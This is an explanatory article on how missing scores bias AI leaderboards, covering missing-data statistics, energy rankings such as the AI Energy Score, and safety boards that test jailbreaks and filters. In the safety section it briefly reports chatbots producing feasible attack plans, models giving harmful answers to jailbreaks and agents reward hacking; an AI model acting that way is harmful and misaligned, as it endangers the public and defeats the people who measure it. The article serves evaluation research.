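# Missing systems and missing results in voluntary AI leaderboards and safety benchmarks

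## How absent scores can bias a leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores. Buyers use these tables to choose products, researchers use them to track progress, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

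Most of the systems in these tables are language models, which are either open or closed. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone with enough hardware can test it. A closed model stays on the developer's machines, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. When a score is missing, an outsider can supply it for an open model without asking anyone, but for a closed model only if the developer at least tolerates the testing.

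Published results can be arranged in a score matrix, with one system in each row and one test in each column. Large score matrices are mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered 188 models and 316 benchmarks and found public scores for 7.6% of the cells. Whether the empty cells mislead readers depends on why they are empty, and therefore on who decided what to publish.

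### Three routes to publication

Some leaderboards publish scores for systems that people submit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran its Open LLM Leaderboard this way until March 2025. Submitters entered open models, and the organisers ran six benchmarks on them with public code. The results then stayed public and could not be changed, a rule that Kearns describes as a guard against selective reporting. Submitters could decide whether to enter a model, but not whether its results were published. Other leaderboards let submitters make both decisions.

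An organiser can also choose the systems and run the tests without waiting for entries. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) did this with HELM, a testing framework that reaches models from many providers through one interface, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. The first models in Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) included closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open models from Meta and Mistral AI. With this approach, systems are missing because of the organiser's budget and interests, or because it lacks access to them.

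The third route is the developer's own release post, technical report, or "system card" that describes a model's testing and risks. The developer controls everything, from the test settings to whether to publish the result. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 language benchmarks in the release of Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of Kimi K2.5, both Chinese models. Even lists this long don't show how many other tests the developers ran.

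In practice, these routes can occur together in one matrix of scores. About half of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept came from someone other than the model's developer. Where two sources disagreed, they used the score from the developer's release post over the one from the independent leaderboard, though they warn that developers' figures may be too favourable.

### Three kinds of missing data

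Statisticians classify missing data by a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which examined when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data incomplete. Let Y be all the entries in the matrix, including unpublished scores and the visible features of each system, such as its developer and release date, which are never missing. Let M be the pattern of gaps, with a one for each public entry and a zero for each absent one. The kinds of missingness differ in how the probability of a pattern m depends on the values y. The definitions below use the stricter notation of *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013).

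Scores are missing completely at random if P(M = m | Y = y) is the same for all values y, for every pattern m. This means that neither a system's scores nor its features affect the chance of a gap. The statistician Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose battery runs out. The leaderboard equivalent is a server that times out on a few test runs at random. The organiser loses information, but the remaining scores are still a fair sample.

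Scores are missing at random if P(M = m | Y = y) takes the same value for any two sets of values that agree on all the entries public under m. The gaps may then depend on public information but not on anything hidden. Despite the name, data missing at random can badly distort an unadjusted average. Suppose an organiser tests all 20 models from large developers, which average 70 points, and a random 20 of the 80 models from small developers, which average 50. The plain average of the tested models is near 60, while the average of all 100 models is 54. An analyst who knows which developers are large can correct this by weighting the group averages by group size: 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54. Rubin's justification for ignoring the process that causes the gaps applies to analyses that model the data properly, not to a plain average of the published scores.

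Scores are missing not at random if the probability that a score is missing still depends on its value after the analyst has accounted for all the public scores. A developer who runs a test and publishes only a flattering result produces such gaps. If that developer tests two models of the same size, released in the same month, the one that did worse is more likely to be missing. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) classifies public tables of models and tasks in general as missing not at random, because researchers choose the datasets on which they report, and notes that reweighting by visible features does not remove the bias. Private trials can produce the same kind of gap. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) takes as its reference case an account that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release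 and released the best.

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, simulated all three kinds of missing data on tables of right and wrong answers. For the first, they removed entries at random. For the second, they made gaps more likely in later rows and columns. For the third, data missing not at random, they picked some questions and deleted every wrong answer to them. Every remaining answer to such a question is correct, whether one in ten models got it right or nine in ten.

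Their examples classify safety refusals, where a model declines to answer, in two ways. They list refusals beside time-outs as gaps that arise completely at random, but also give safety mechanisms as a reason for gaps not at random. The second reading is usually better, because a model refuses on account of what the question asks. If the analyst has recorded each question's topic and the topic fully explains the refusals, the gaps are missing at random. If the model also tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong, the gaps are not missing at random. The name of a cause, such as "refusal", "time-out" or "opt-out", therefore doesn't determine the kind of gap.

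Seaman and colleagues found that the literature uses "missing at random" both for a condition on the pattern of missing data that actually occurred, which was Rubin's meaning, and for a stronger condition on every pattern that could have occurred. If all developers publish their scores one year, but any of them would have hidden a bad score, the data meet Rubin's condition because nothing is missing, but fail the stronger one. Anyone who wants to rely on next year's leaderboard needs the stronger condition to hold.

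### A gap that probably did no damage

The Open LLM Leaderboard held 4,576 models when it closed, and Kearns found that 181 of them lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between the missing results and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models, leaving 4,395 for the analysis.

This was a sensible decision, although the check cannot prove that the gaps were random. It compares complete and incomplete models using observed data, but whether the gaps are random depends on the missing scores. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) warns in its *Statistical Standards* that such comparisons are limited because the known features of survey respondents are often only weakly related to the answers of interest. Kearns was better placed than most survey statisticians, since a model's overall performance on other tests is a good guide to its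 missing score. In addition, 96% of the models were complete, well above the 85% response rate below which NCES requires a bias analysis.

That 96% describes only the models that someone had entered. The leaderboard excluded closed models, and Kearns adds that commercial developers may release only the models that do well in internal tests. The data are therefore nearly complete for questions about entered models, but much less so for questions about all language models, and comparisons among the 4,576 models can't show how the missing ones affect the results.

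### How far off is the average?

Suppose there are N systems in the population a reader cares about, and n of them are listed. Write f = n/N for the listed share. The average over the whole population is a weighted mix of two averages:

true average = f × (listed average) + (1 − f) × (missing average)

Subtract this from the listed average and the error appears:

listed average − true average = (1 − f) × (listed average − missing average)

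The error in the average score is the share of systems missing times the gap between the average scores of the listed and missing systems. In Kearns's case, the 181 incomplete models were 4% of the total. If they had scored 10 points below the others on average, dropping them would have raised the overall average by only 0.4 points.

Because the error is a product, coverage alone does not determine it. According to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a compilation of 59 studies found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its measured bias. In one comparison, a quick poll with a 25% response rate and a slower one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. Likewise, a leaderboard can be accurate with only a tenth of the field, or misleading with nine tenths of it if the missing systems would score very differently.

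Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the same error so that the selection shows up as a correlation. Let R equal 1 for a listed system and 0 for a missing one, and let G be the system's score. Pick a system uniformly from the whole population, and write E for the average over such picks. The listed average is E(RG)/E(R), and E(R) is just f. So the error is

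E(RG)/f − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R)E(G)]/f = Cov(R, G)/f

A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, a yes-or-no variable, is √(f(1 − f)). Call the correlation between R and G ρ, and the standard deviation of the scores σ. Then

listed average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This formula is plain algebra and holds for any set of scores, provided the recorded scores are correct. Suppose a leaderboard lists a quarter of the field, and the correlation between being listed and scoring well is 0.2. The middle factor is √(0.75/0.25) = √3, or about 1.73, so the listed average is too high by 0.2 × 1.73, or about 0.35 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the error is about 3.5 points. By the first formula, the listed systems then outscore the missing ones by about 4.6 points on average, a gap that would not seem alarming.

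Nobody can estimate ρ from the leaderboard itself, because every system on it has R = 1. Meng could work it out for a large US election survey only after the votes had been counted. For reported support for Donald Trump in 2016, ρ was about −0.005, and even that small correlation made some 2.3 million responses only as informative as a random sample of about 400 people. A leaderboard's missing scores are seldom revealed later, so readers have to assume a plausible range for ρ or work out bounds that hold whatever the missing scores are.

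### The same gap, different questions

Both formulas concern the average score, but the target quantity, which is what a reader wants to learn from the scores, may be something else. A buyer wants to find the best system, a regulator worried about accidents wants to find the worst, a developer wants to know its own rank, and a forecaster wants to know the trend. In the invented example below, ten systems took the same test, and the developers of four did not publish their results.

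| System | Release year | Score | Public? | Rank among all ten | Rank among the six public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 84 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 80 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 76 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 70 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1 | 60 | yes | 5 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 52 | no | 6 | – |
| G | 1 | 50 | yes | 7 | 6 |
| H | 2 | 46 | no | 8 | – |
| I | 2 | 42 | no | 9 | – |
| J | 1 | 40 | no | 10 | – |

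The four absences have these effects:

| Target quantity | All ten systems | Six public systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 70 |
| Best score | 84 | 84 |
| Worst score | 40 | 50 |
| Position of G | 7th of 10 | last of 6 |
| Change in average, year 1 to year 2 | 0 | +15 |
| Lead of B over D | 10 | 10 |

The best score is unaffected because the developers who withheld scores had weak systems. The worst published score is 10 points higher than the true worst. G appears to be last, although it beats three systems. The trend is distorted most. The true average was the same in both years, but the published average rose 15 points because the share of developers withholding scores grew from one in five to three in five.

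Surveys of volunteering in the United States seem to have gone wrong in the same way. People who volunteer are more likely to answer surveys, so as response rates fell, volunteers made up a growing share of respondents. The National Research Council reports that the estimates did not show the decline seen in other measures of social engagement. Volunteers were more likely to respond even within demographic groups, so the usual weighting could not remove the bias. The Council concludes that bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. Meng's formula has no counterpart for the best and worst scores, and Meng calls defining a suitable measure of data quality for a maximum or minimum an open problem.

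B's lead over D is reliable because both scores are public and neither depends on which other systems were tested. Both conditions can fail. Some leaderboards score a system by the share of other systems it beats. There, B gets 80% and D 40% among the six public systems, against 89% and 67% among all ten, so leaving out four systems widens the gap between B and D from 22 to 40 percentage points. And if B's score of 80 is the best of many private attempts while D's 70 comes from a single attempt, the comparison is unfair even though no system is missing from the table.

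### Why more systems need not help

Listing more systems makes a leaderboard more accurate if the correlation ρ stays the same. At ρ = 0.2, the error falls from 0.35 standard deviations with a quarter of the field listed to 0.20 with half and 0.12 with three quarters. But ρ can change as systems are added. Suppose A's developer had also withheld its score at first. The five remaining public scores average 67.2, already above the true average of 60. Adding A raises the average to 70, further from the true value, because A is another strong system and the weak ones are still missing.

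Often the listed share does not rise, because the field grows as fast as the leaderboard. If developers release 40 systems and list 10, with the correlation again at 0.2, the listed average is 0.35 standard deviations too high. When they have released 160 and listed 40 by the same rule, the average is still too high by the same amount, but the usual standard error, σ/√n, has halved from 0.32σ to 0.16σ. A conventional 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the average, contains the true value in the first case but not in the second. More data of the same quality therefore make people surer of a wrong answer, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

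Meng also expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen systems that would estimate the average equally well. It is about seven for the 10 listed systems and about eight for the 40.

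## Systems that developers do not enter: energy and efficiency rankings

The simplest way for a developer to keep a system's score out of a table is to opt out, which means choosing not to enter the system in an evaluation that is open to it. A system can also be missing because the organiser excluded it, in which case the rules, the test software or the budget keep it out whatever its developer wants. A missing system counts as an opt-out only if the developer could have got it into the table by its own action under the existing rules.

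Some systems are missing from energy rankings because their developers opted out, and others because the organiser's software cannot run closed models. The opt-outs are more worrying, because developers usually have some idea how their systems would score and may stay away for that reason. The software limitation excludes efficient and wasteful closed models alike.

### The AI Energy Score

In February 2025 Hugging Face, the software company Salesforce, the model developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University launched the AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models by the electricity they use. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) gives its size at launch as 166 models across ten tasks, such as generating text, generating images and summarising. According to the documentation of AI Energy Score, each task has 1,000 queries. A model answers them one at a time on NVIDIA's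 H100, a chip common in data centres, and goes through the whole set ten times. Its score is the average energy used by the chip per 1,000 queries, in watt-hours. (A 50-watt light bulb uses 50 watt-hours in an hour.)

Anyone can request a test of an open model. For closed models, the organisers built a Docker container, a software package that runs the same test on any suitable machine. The developer runs it privately and uploads the logs. Under the terms of AI Energy Score's *Submission Portal*, the organisers may publish the energy figures but not the proprietary settings, and the developer vouches that the logs are unaltered and that the run reflects the model customers get. A closed developer that does not submit results has therefore opted out, at least formally.

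In April 2025, two months after the launch, the organisers publicly asked corporate customers to demand energy scores in their tenders and contracts. Closed developers had yet to submit the models they had in production "or share this data in any other way", according to Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (2025). That month, 15 of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' queries to many models, were closed.

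The appeal is slightly overstated. At the launch, Salesforce said it would be the first developer to disclose energy data for its proprietary models under the scheme, and its TextBase-70B is in the table with five stars. But Salesforce helped create the scheme, so its entry is weak evidence of how other closed developers would respond to an invitation.

The second version of AI Energy Score, in December 2025, added a separate category for reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) reported that the organisers tested 40 open models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and that reasoning used 30 times more energy on average. Because the organisers ran the tests, a company's name in the table does not show that the company took part. OpenAI appears with its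 open gpt-oss models, but the December table has no commercial GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

As of September 2026, still no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Boris Gamazaychikov, who co-led the AI Energy Score, now runs Sustainable AI Group, a research company that estimates the energy use of closed models from tests on open ones. The company writes that direct measurement "isn't possible" for closed models. This is true for outsiders, but developers could measure their own models at any time.

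### How absent models change the stars

The AI Energy Score gives each model between one and five stars as well as a figure in watt-hours. The documentation describes the stars as relative to the other models tested. For each task the organisers take the range from the lowest energy use to the highest and cut it into five bands of equal width. If a model uses E watt-hours, its position in the range is

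p = (E − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A model with p below 0.2 gets five stars, one between 0.2 and 0.4 gets four, and so on down to one star for p above 0.8. The organisers rate text generation models separately in three size classes.

The documentation also gives a different rule, under which the 20% of models that use the most energy get one star and the 20% that use the least get five. This rule puts equal numbers of models in each group instead of dividing the energy range into equal widths. The published stars fit the equal-width rule, but the direction of the effect is the same under both.

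Suppose the table lists five models, and five others in the same class, which their developers did not enter, would use 80, 110, 140, 180 and 210 watt-hours. All the figures are invented.

| Model | Watt-hours | Stars among the five listed | Stars among all ten (bands of equal width) | Stars among all ten (equal numbers of models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| W | 24 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
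| X | 36 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 47 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 60 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

With only five models, the bands are 10 watt-hours wide. With all ten, they are 40 watt-hours wide, so every model that uses up to 50 watt-hours earns five stars. Model Z's rating rises from one star to four, although its efficiency has not changed.

In the formula, a new model that uses more energy than every listed model raises the top of the range and lowers p for the others, so they can gain stars but not lose them. A new model that is more efficient than all the others has the opposite effect. Under the equal-width rule, a new model between the two extremes doesn't change any other model's stars. If the absent models are the ones that use the most energy, the listed models look worse than they would in the full field. A developer that keeps an inefficient model out avoids a one-star label and also holds down its competitors'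 ratings.

On the real table, the inclusion of one high-energy model raised another model's star rating. In December 2025 the organisers tested twelve models in the smallest text-generation class with reasoning turned off. IBM's granite-4.0-h-tiny used 81.82 watt-hours, and the next highest used 34.39. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 18.42 and got five stars. It would get three if IBM's model were removed and the bands redrawn.

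According to the documentation, the organisers will recalibrate every model's stars at each update, but the stars in the December table fit bands drawn separately for the February and December tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has three stars at 17.38 watt-hours. It was tested in February against models that used no more than 28.74 watt-hours. Phi-4-reasoning-plus uses more energy but has five stars. If the organisers drew one set of bands for the whole class, Llama 3.1 8B would get five stars and Phi-4-reasoning-plus four.

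A missing model can affect star ratings only within its own size class. A very large closed model, for example, would join the class for models with more than 66 billion parameters, so adding it would not change the stars of small models. Missing models do not affect the watt-hour figures at all, because these depend only on the model, the task and the hardware. A buyer comparing two listed models should therefore use the watt-hour figures rather than the stars.

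### Rankings that closed models cannot enter

The University of Michigan's ML.ENERGY Leaderboard measures only models that its researchers can run. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 in February 2026, with OpenAI's gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 among the new models and tests on two generations of NVIDIA chips. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) reports that the software cannot evaluate queries to proprietary models, though companies can download it and test their own models on their own hardware. Closed models are missing from this leaderboard because the organiser excludes them.

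The energy ranking by the evaluation company Vals AI is a harder case. *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* (Fowler, Almatov and Fein, 2026) estimated the energy that models would use on about 2,000 long work tasks in fields such as finance, coding and law. The organisers included only open models because the estimates need each model's parameter count, which closed developers keep secret. This is still exclusion, since no developer turned down an invitation, but a developer could end it by publishing its models' parameter counts.

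Gemini's absence from the AI Energy Score is closer to exclusion than to opting out, even though Google is formally invited to submit it. The benchmark's container checks that it is running on H100 chips, but Google serves Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. Google might be able to move Gemini to H100s for the test, but it could then hardly vouch that the result reflected the production model.

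### Choosing which tests to enter

MLPerf is an industry benchmark suite that compares the speed of hardware and software on AI tasks. Its entrants are mostly makers of chips and computers, and they choose which tests to enter. AI Energy Score describes MLPerf's energy measurement as optional, with performance still the main emphasis. A potential entrant can therefore stay out of MLPerf, skip some of the tests, or submit speed results without energy measurements.

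MLPerf's training benchmark, which measures how long a system takes to train a model, has no single summary score, partly because submitters leave tests out. Some omissions are reasonable, since some tests are impractical on the largest systems and some chips are meant for only a few applications. But averages over whichever tests each company chose would not be comparable, and a company could raise its average by dropping its worst test.

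Optional energy measurement has produced very uneven coverage. A 2024 paper on MLPerf Power, the energy part of the suite, reports 1,841 results, of which only 12 were for training. Nearly all the rest were for inference, the running of a finished model. Energy use is much harder to measure for training on thousands of chips than for one server answering queries, which may explain much of the gap. Readers who want to compare how efficiently systems train models therefore have only 12 results to use.

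### Counting models and counting use

A table with 166 models sounds comprehensive. Whether it is depends on how one counts. Coverage by number is the share of models that have a published result. Coverage weighted by use counts each model in proportion to how much people use it. Write uᵢ for model i's share of all use, with the shares adding up to one, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the model has a result and 0 if it has none. With N models,

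coverage by number = (R₁ + … + R_N)/N

coverage by use = u₁R₁ + … + u_N R_N

Coverage by use minus coverage by number equals N × Cov(u, R), where N is the number of models, u is a model's share of total use, and R is 1 if the model has published results and 0 if it doesn't. The two measures agree only when popular models are as likely as others to have results. If 90 of 100 models have published results but each of those 90 accounts for 0.1% of use, coverage is 90% by number and 9% by use.

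Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, measured something close to this with OpenRouter's traffic for May 2025. They sorted models into three groups. Direct disclosure means that the developer reported energy use or greenhouse gas emissions. Indirect disclosure means that the developer released the weights or data about the computing used in training, so that outsiders can make an estimate. The remaining models had no disclosure. Weighted by tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, the shares were:

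| Disclosure | Of the 20 most-used models | Of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 (5%) | 2% |
| Indirect | 3 (15%) | 14% |
| None | 16 (80%) | 84% |

The two columns are close because the list contains only popular models. They would differ much more if the comparison covered all existing models.

The share of all use without disclosure was probably higher than 84%. OpenRouter's customers are largely programmers who pick and switch models, and its traffic excludes people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, which run on closed models. Disclosure here can also mean a figure for training alone, so even within the 2%, users may not have been able to look up how much energy a query used.

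The right way to weight coverage depends on the question. A researcher who studies which designs save energy may want coverage that counts every model equally, because an unpopular model can be as informative as a popular one. Someone who wonders whether their usual chatbot is in the table wants coverage weighted by use. For the total electricity that AI consumes, the natural weight is each model's energy use, but those data are missing. Tokens are an imperfect substitute because a large model uses more energy per token than a small one.

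### Why a company's own figure does not fill the gap

Three companies have published an energy figure for a typical query. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, list 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, 0.24 for the median Gemini text prompt and a median of 0.31 from Microsoft Research. These figures are a poor basis for a ranking because OpenAI's is an average and the other two are medians, and because the companies differ in what they count as part of serving a query and in how much of their method they explain.

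The choice between median and average matters a lot because a few requests use far more energy than the rest. In Garland and Heneghan's model of a university's AI use, the highest-energy 10% of requests use about 60% of the electricity. To illustrate with ten requests, suppose nine use 0.24 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 3.24. The total is 5.4 watt-hours, and the tenth request accounts for 60% of it. Multiplying the median by ten would give only 2.4 watt-hours.

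The error grows when an AI agent calls a model many times to answer one visible prompt. Garland and Heneghan calculate that an institution would miss between 70% and 93% of its modelled electricity use if it multiplied a typical per-prompt figure by its number of visible prompts. The share missed depends on how heavily the institution relies on AI. Their calculation uses many assumed inputs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that this method underestimates electricity use.

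Even a perfectly accurate average for ChatGPT would not show how OpenAI's models compare, because it combines all the models that served the queries. It also could not be entered in the AI Energy Score, which counts only the energy an H100 uses to answer a fixed set of queries one by one. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt equals 240 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts, but it is not comparable with AI Energy Score results because it covers real users' prompts on Google's chips.

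Prices cannot substitute for missing energy results. Sustainable AI Group found that the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons between two models. Fowler and colleagues estimate that two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, have roughly the same environmental footprint, although Kimi K3's output tokens cost almost 15 times as much.

### Do developers stay away because of their scores?

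Trade secrecy, unsuitable hardware or cost could each keep closed developers out of the rankings, whatever their models would score. The same entries would be missing if developers stayed out because their models would do badly, but the scores would then be missing not at random.

Cost is the weakest of these explanations, at least for the large companies. The model that used the most energy in the December table needed about 19,000 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, so ten runs take 190 kilowatt-hours. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so this is at least 270 hours of chip time. At an assumed $5 an hour, that is around $1,400, and a model that used ten times as much energy would cost about $14,000 to test on one task. Staff time to adapt a model to the test software would add to this. The total may well deter a small developer, but it is very unlikely to deter OpenAI or Google.

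Hardware is a good explanation for Gemini's absence. It partly explains the absence of other closed models, because the container accepts only models that work with two particular software libraries and the test handles one query at a time. Commercial services use chips more efficiently by processing many queries together, so a developer could fairly object that the test would make its model look more wasteful than it is in service. But a developer that stays away for this reason is still doing so because of the result it expects, so its result is missing not at random even if the objection is right. Unsuitable hardware also does not prevent a company from publishing figures for each of its models by its own method, though Google has published only a single median alongside its detailed method.

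The container keeps a model's weights private, but the published energy figure would still reveal something about the model, which strengthens the case for trade secrecy. On the same hardware, energy use tends to rise with model size. Meta's Llama 2 used 16.44 watt-hours in its 7-billion-parameter version and 26.10 in its 13-billion-parameter version. A competitor could therefore use the energy figure to guess a closed model's size, and then what it costs to serve. Luccioni and colleagues note that companies often cite competition to justify their silence, and answer that food makers compete too and still have to list their ingredients. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, but it does not show that the companies' stated reason is false.

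The history of disclosure is consistent with developers withholding figures either to protect secrets or to avoid embarrassment. Among 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025, Luccioni and colleagues found that direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and fell sharply as commercial closed models spread after ChatGPT. Models became more valuable in those years, which would strengthen the motive for secrecy, but many also became larger and used more energy, which would make disclosure more embarrassing.

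The best evidence that companies don't choose which models to enter by score is that their lighter models are missing too. Sustainable AI Group estimates that the most capable tiers of closed models, such as Anthropic's Opus, use nearly four times as much energy on average as lighter ones such as Haiku. A company that hid only its bad results would have reason to enter its lighter models and leave out its most capable ones, but the large closed developers have entered neither. This looks more like a company-wide policy than a choice model by model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a light model may still compare badly with open models of its own size, and a company may adopt a blanket policy because it expects poor results overall. Companies may also be selective about the figures they do publish. Google described its median as "substantially lower than many public estimates", as Metz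 and Bass reported, and a company with a worse figure would have had less reason to release it.

Secrecy probably explains most of the absences, with hardware important for Gemini, and nobody has shown that developers stay away because of their scores. But even if being closed were the whole explanation, the average would be hard to correct. The scores would then be missing at random, because anyone can see whether a model is closed. That was enough to correct the average in the earlier example of large and small developers, where the tested models from small developers could represent the untested ones. On the AI Energy Score, Salesforce's few entries would have to represent every closed model.

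## Systems that outside evaluators cannot or do not test

Evaluators need the developer's help to measure a closed model's energy use, but they can usually test its safeguards with only a paid account. Developers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers, and an evaluator can use it to send harmful requests as an attacker would. Safety leaderboards can therefore list models that their developers did not submit. A model may be missing because the evaluator chose not to test it or lacked the money to do so, or because the developer has not released it.

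None of these absences is an opt-out, because the developer did not turn down an evaluation that was open to the model. An unreleased model comes close, but its developer's decision was about release, and it keeps the model off every public leaderboard. The absence can still depend on the score the model would have received, since evaluators tend to pick prominent models and developers sometimes hold a model back because it is dangerous.

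### What three safety boards cover

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 with four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests use jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Of 1,000 random combinations of known tricks, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for the other two models.

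The AI security company Gray Swan covers many more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports, and the company says it tests each new release and publishes every result. Yet only 54 models (69% of the 78 reports) have a result for chemical misuse, and only 20 (26%) have one for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. A ranking that combined the two could include at most 20 models. Coverage differs even between new models. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon, dated one day later in November 2026, has eight.

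The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations and rewards a model for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The launch chart shows 26 of 56 models.

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models included | Latest flagships of four leading developers | Each new release, by the company's account | 56 closed and open models |
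| Who is absent | Open models and all other developers | 24 of the 78 reported models on chemical misuse, 58 on reward hacking | Models with neither a public service nor public weights |
| Can developers decline? | Developers could correct facts before publication, but had no stated veto | The front page mentions no way to decline | Testing needs no submission from the developer |
| A prompt that the provider's filter blocks | Counts as a resisted attack | Probably counts as a resisted attack | Apparently counts as a refusal, which costs points if the request was harmless |

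A developer has much less control over these boards than over boards that rely on it to upload a log file. It could still close an evaluator's account, but it would have to do so openly or risk being noticed.

### Prompts that a filter blocks

Closed models usually come with filters, separate programs that stop a suspicious prompt or answer. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to a closed model. The filter blocks 60, and the model gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 40. If a block counts as a resisted attack, the attacks succeed 10% of the time. If the evaluator discards the blocked requests, the success rate is 25%. Without the filter, the model would have given harmful answers to somewhere between 10 and 70 of the requests.

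The right figure depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. Timm and colleagues measure what an attacker can get out of the whole service, so they count an attack as successful only if the complete system returns a harmful answer. By that measure, the figure is 10% and no data are missing. Gray Swan reports the chance of a break per attempt, which suggests that it counts attacks the same way.

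The 60 blocked prompts are missing data for anyone asking what would happen if a thief stole the weights. An input filter reads only the prompt, which the evaluator also has, so the answers it prevents are missing at random. This may not help much, because the evaluator may have no similar prompts that got through. An output filter reads the model's answer and blocks it for being harmful, so those answers are missing not at random. If an accurate output filter had made all 60 blocks, the model's own figure would be close to 70%.

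A service that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. The Artificial Analysis index prevents this by including harmless requests. Its launch article also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with safety filters included, but runs open models on local machines without filters, arguing that a motivated attacker would do the same. This fairly compares what an attacker faces, but it is a poor comparison of the models themselves because a closed model may do better because of its filter. The difference is therefore of little use to a hospital that plans to run an open model behind its own filter.

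### Popularity, budgets and top-ten lists

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested whether chatbots would help plan attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), the GAO chose the four most popular AI platforms based on usage statistics, and all four produced feasible plans. FAR.AI looked for "leading providers" and selected the same four companies. The second evaluation therefore added evidence only about companies that had already been tested.

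If evaluators choose models by popularity alone, the scores of unpopular models are missing at random, but weighting cannot correct the average when no unpopular model has a score. The direction of the error is also hard to guess, because smaller developers have less money for safeguards but their models may be less capable of helping an attacker.

Selecting models by popularity also limits what readers can conclude about groups of models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models fared worst on a new tracker of AI agents' behavior, apparently Gray Swan's. That may well be true of the open models on the tracker, but it would hold for open models in general only if the tested ones resembled the many that nobody has tested.

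Some gaps that evaluators create are harmless. The GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, a bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, so half of the eight possible results are missing completely at random.

Budgets can also produce gaps that do little damage. FAR.AI had 1,500 attacks, 360 harmful requests and four models, or 2.16 million combinations, and Timm and colleagues judged that running them all would be "prohibitively expensive". They first tried each attack on only eight requests per field, and dropped it for a given model and field if it worked on fewer than four. Whether a result is missing depends on those first eight results, which the evaluators have, so the data are missing at random. Little is lost, because an attack that truly works on 75% of requests would fail this first screen only about 3% of the time.

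A top-ten list is worse, because whether a model appears depends on its score. *Model Security Leaderboards*, from the start-up CalypsoAI, presented only the ten models that best resisted attacks, and the security company F5 kept that format after taking over CalypsoAI and its board. In the trend chart of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, each line follows a provider's best model in that month's top ten, and a gap means that the provider had no model in it. If a provider's score collapses, its line therefore stops instead of falling. F5 Labs does at least publish this rule, so readers can tell what a gap means.

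### Finding the weakest model

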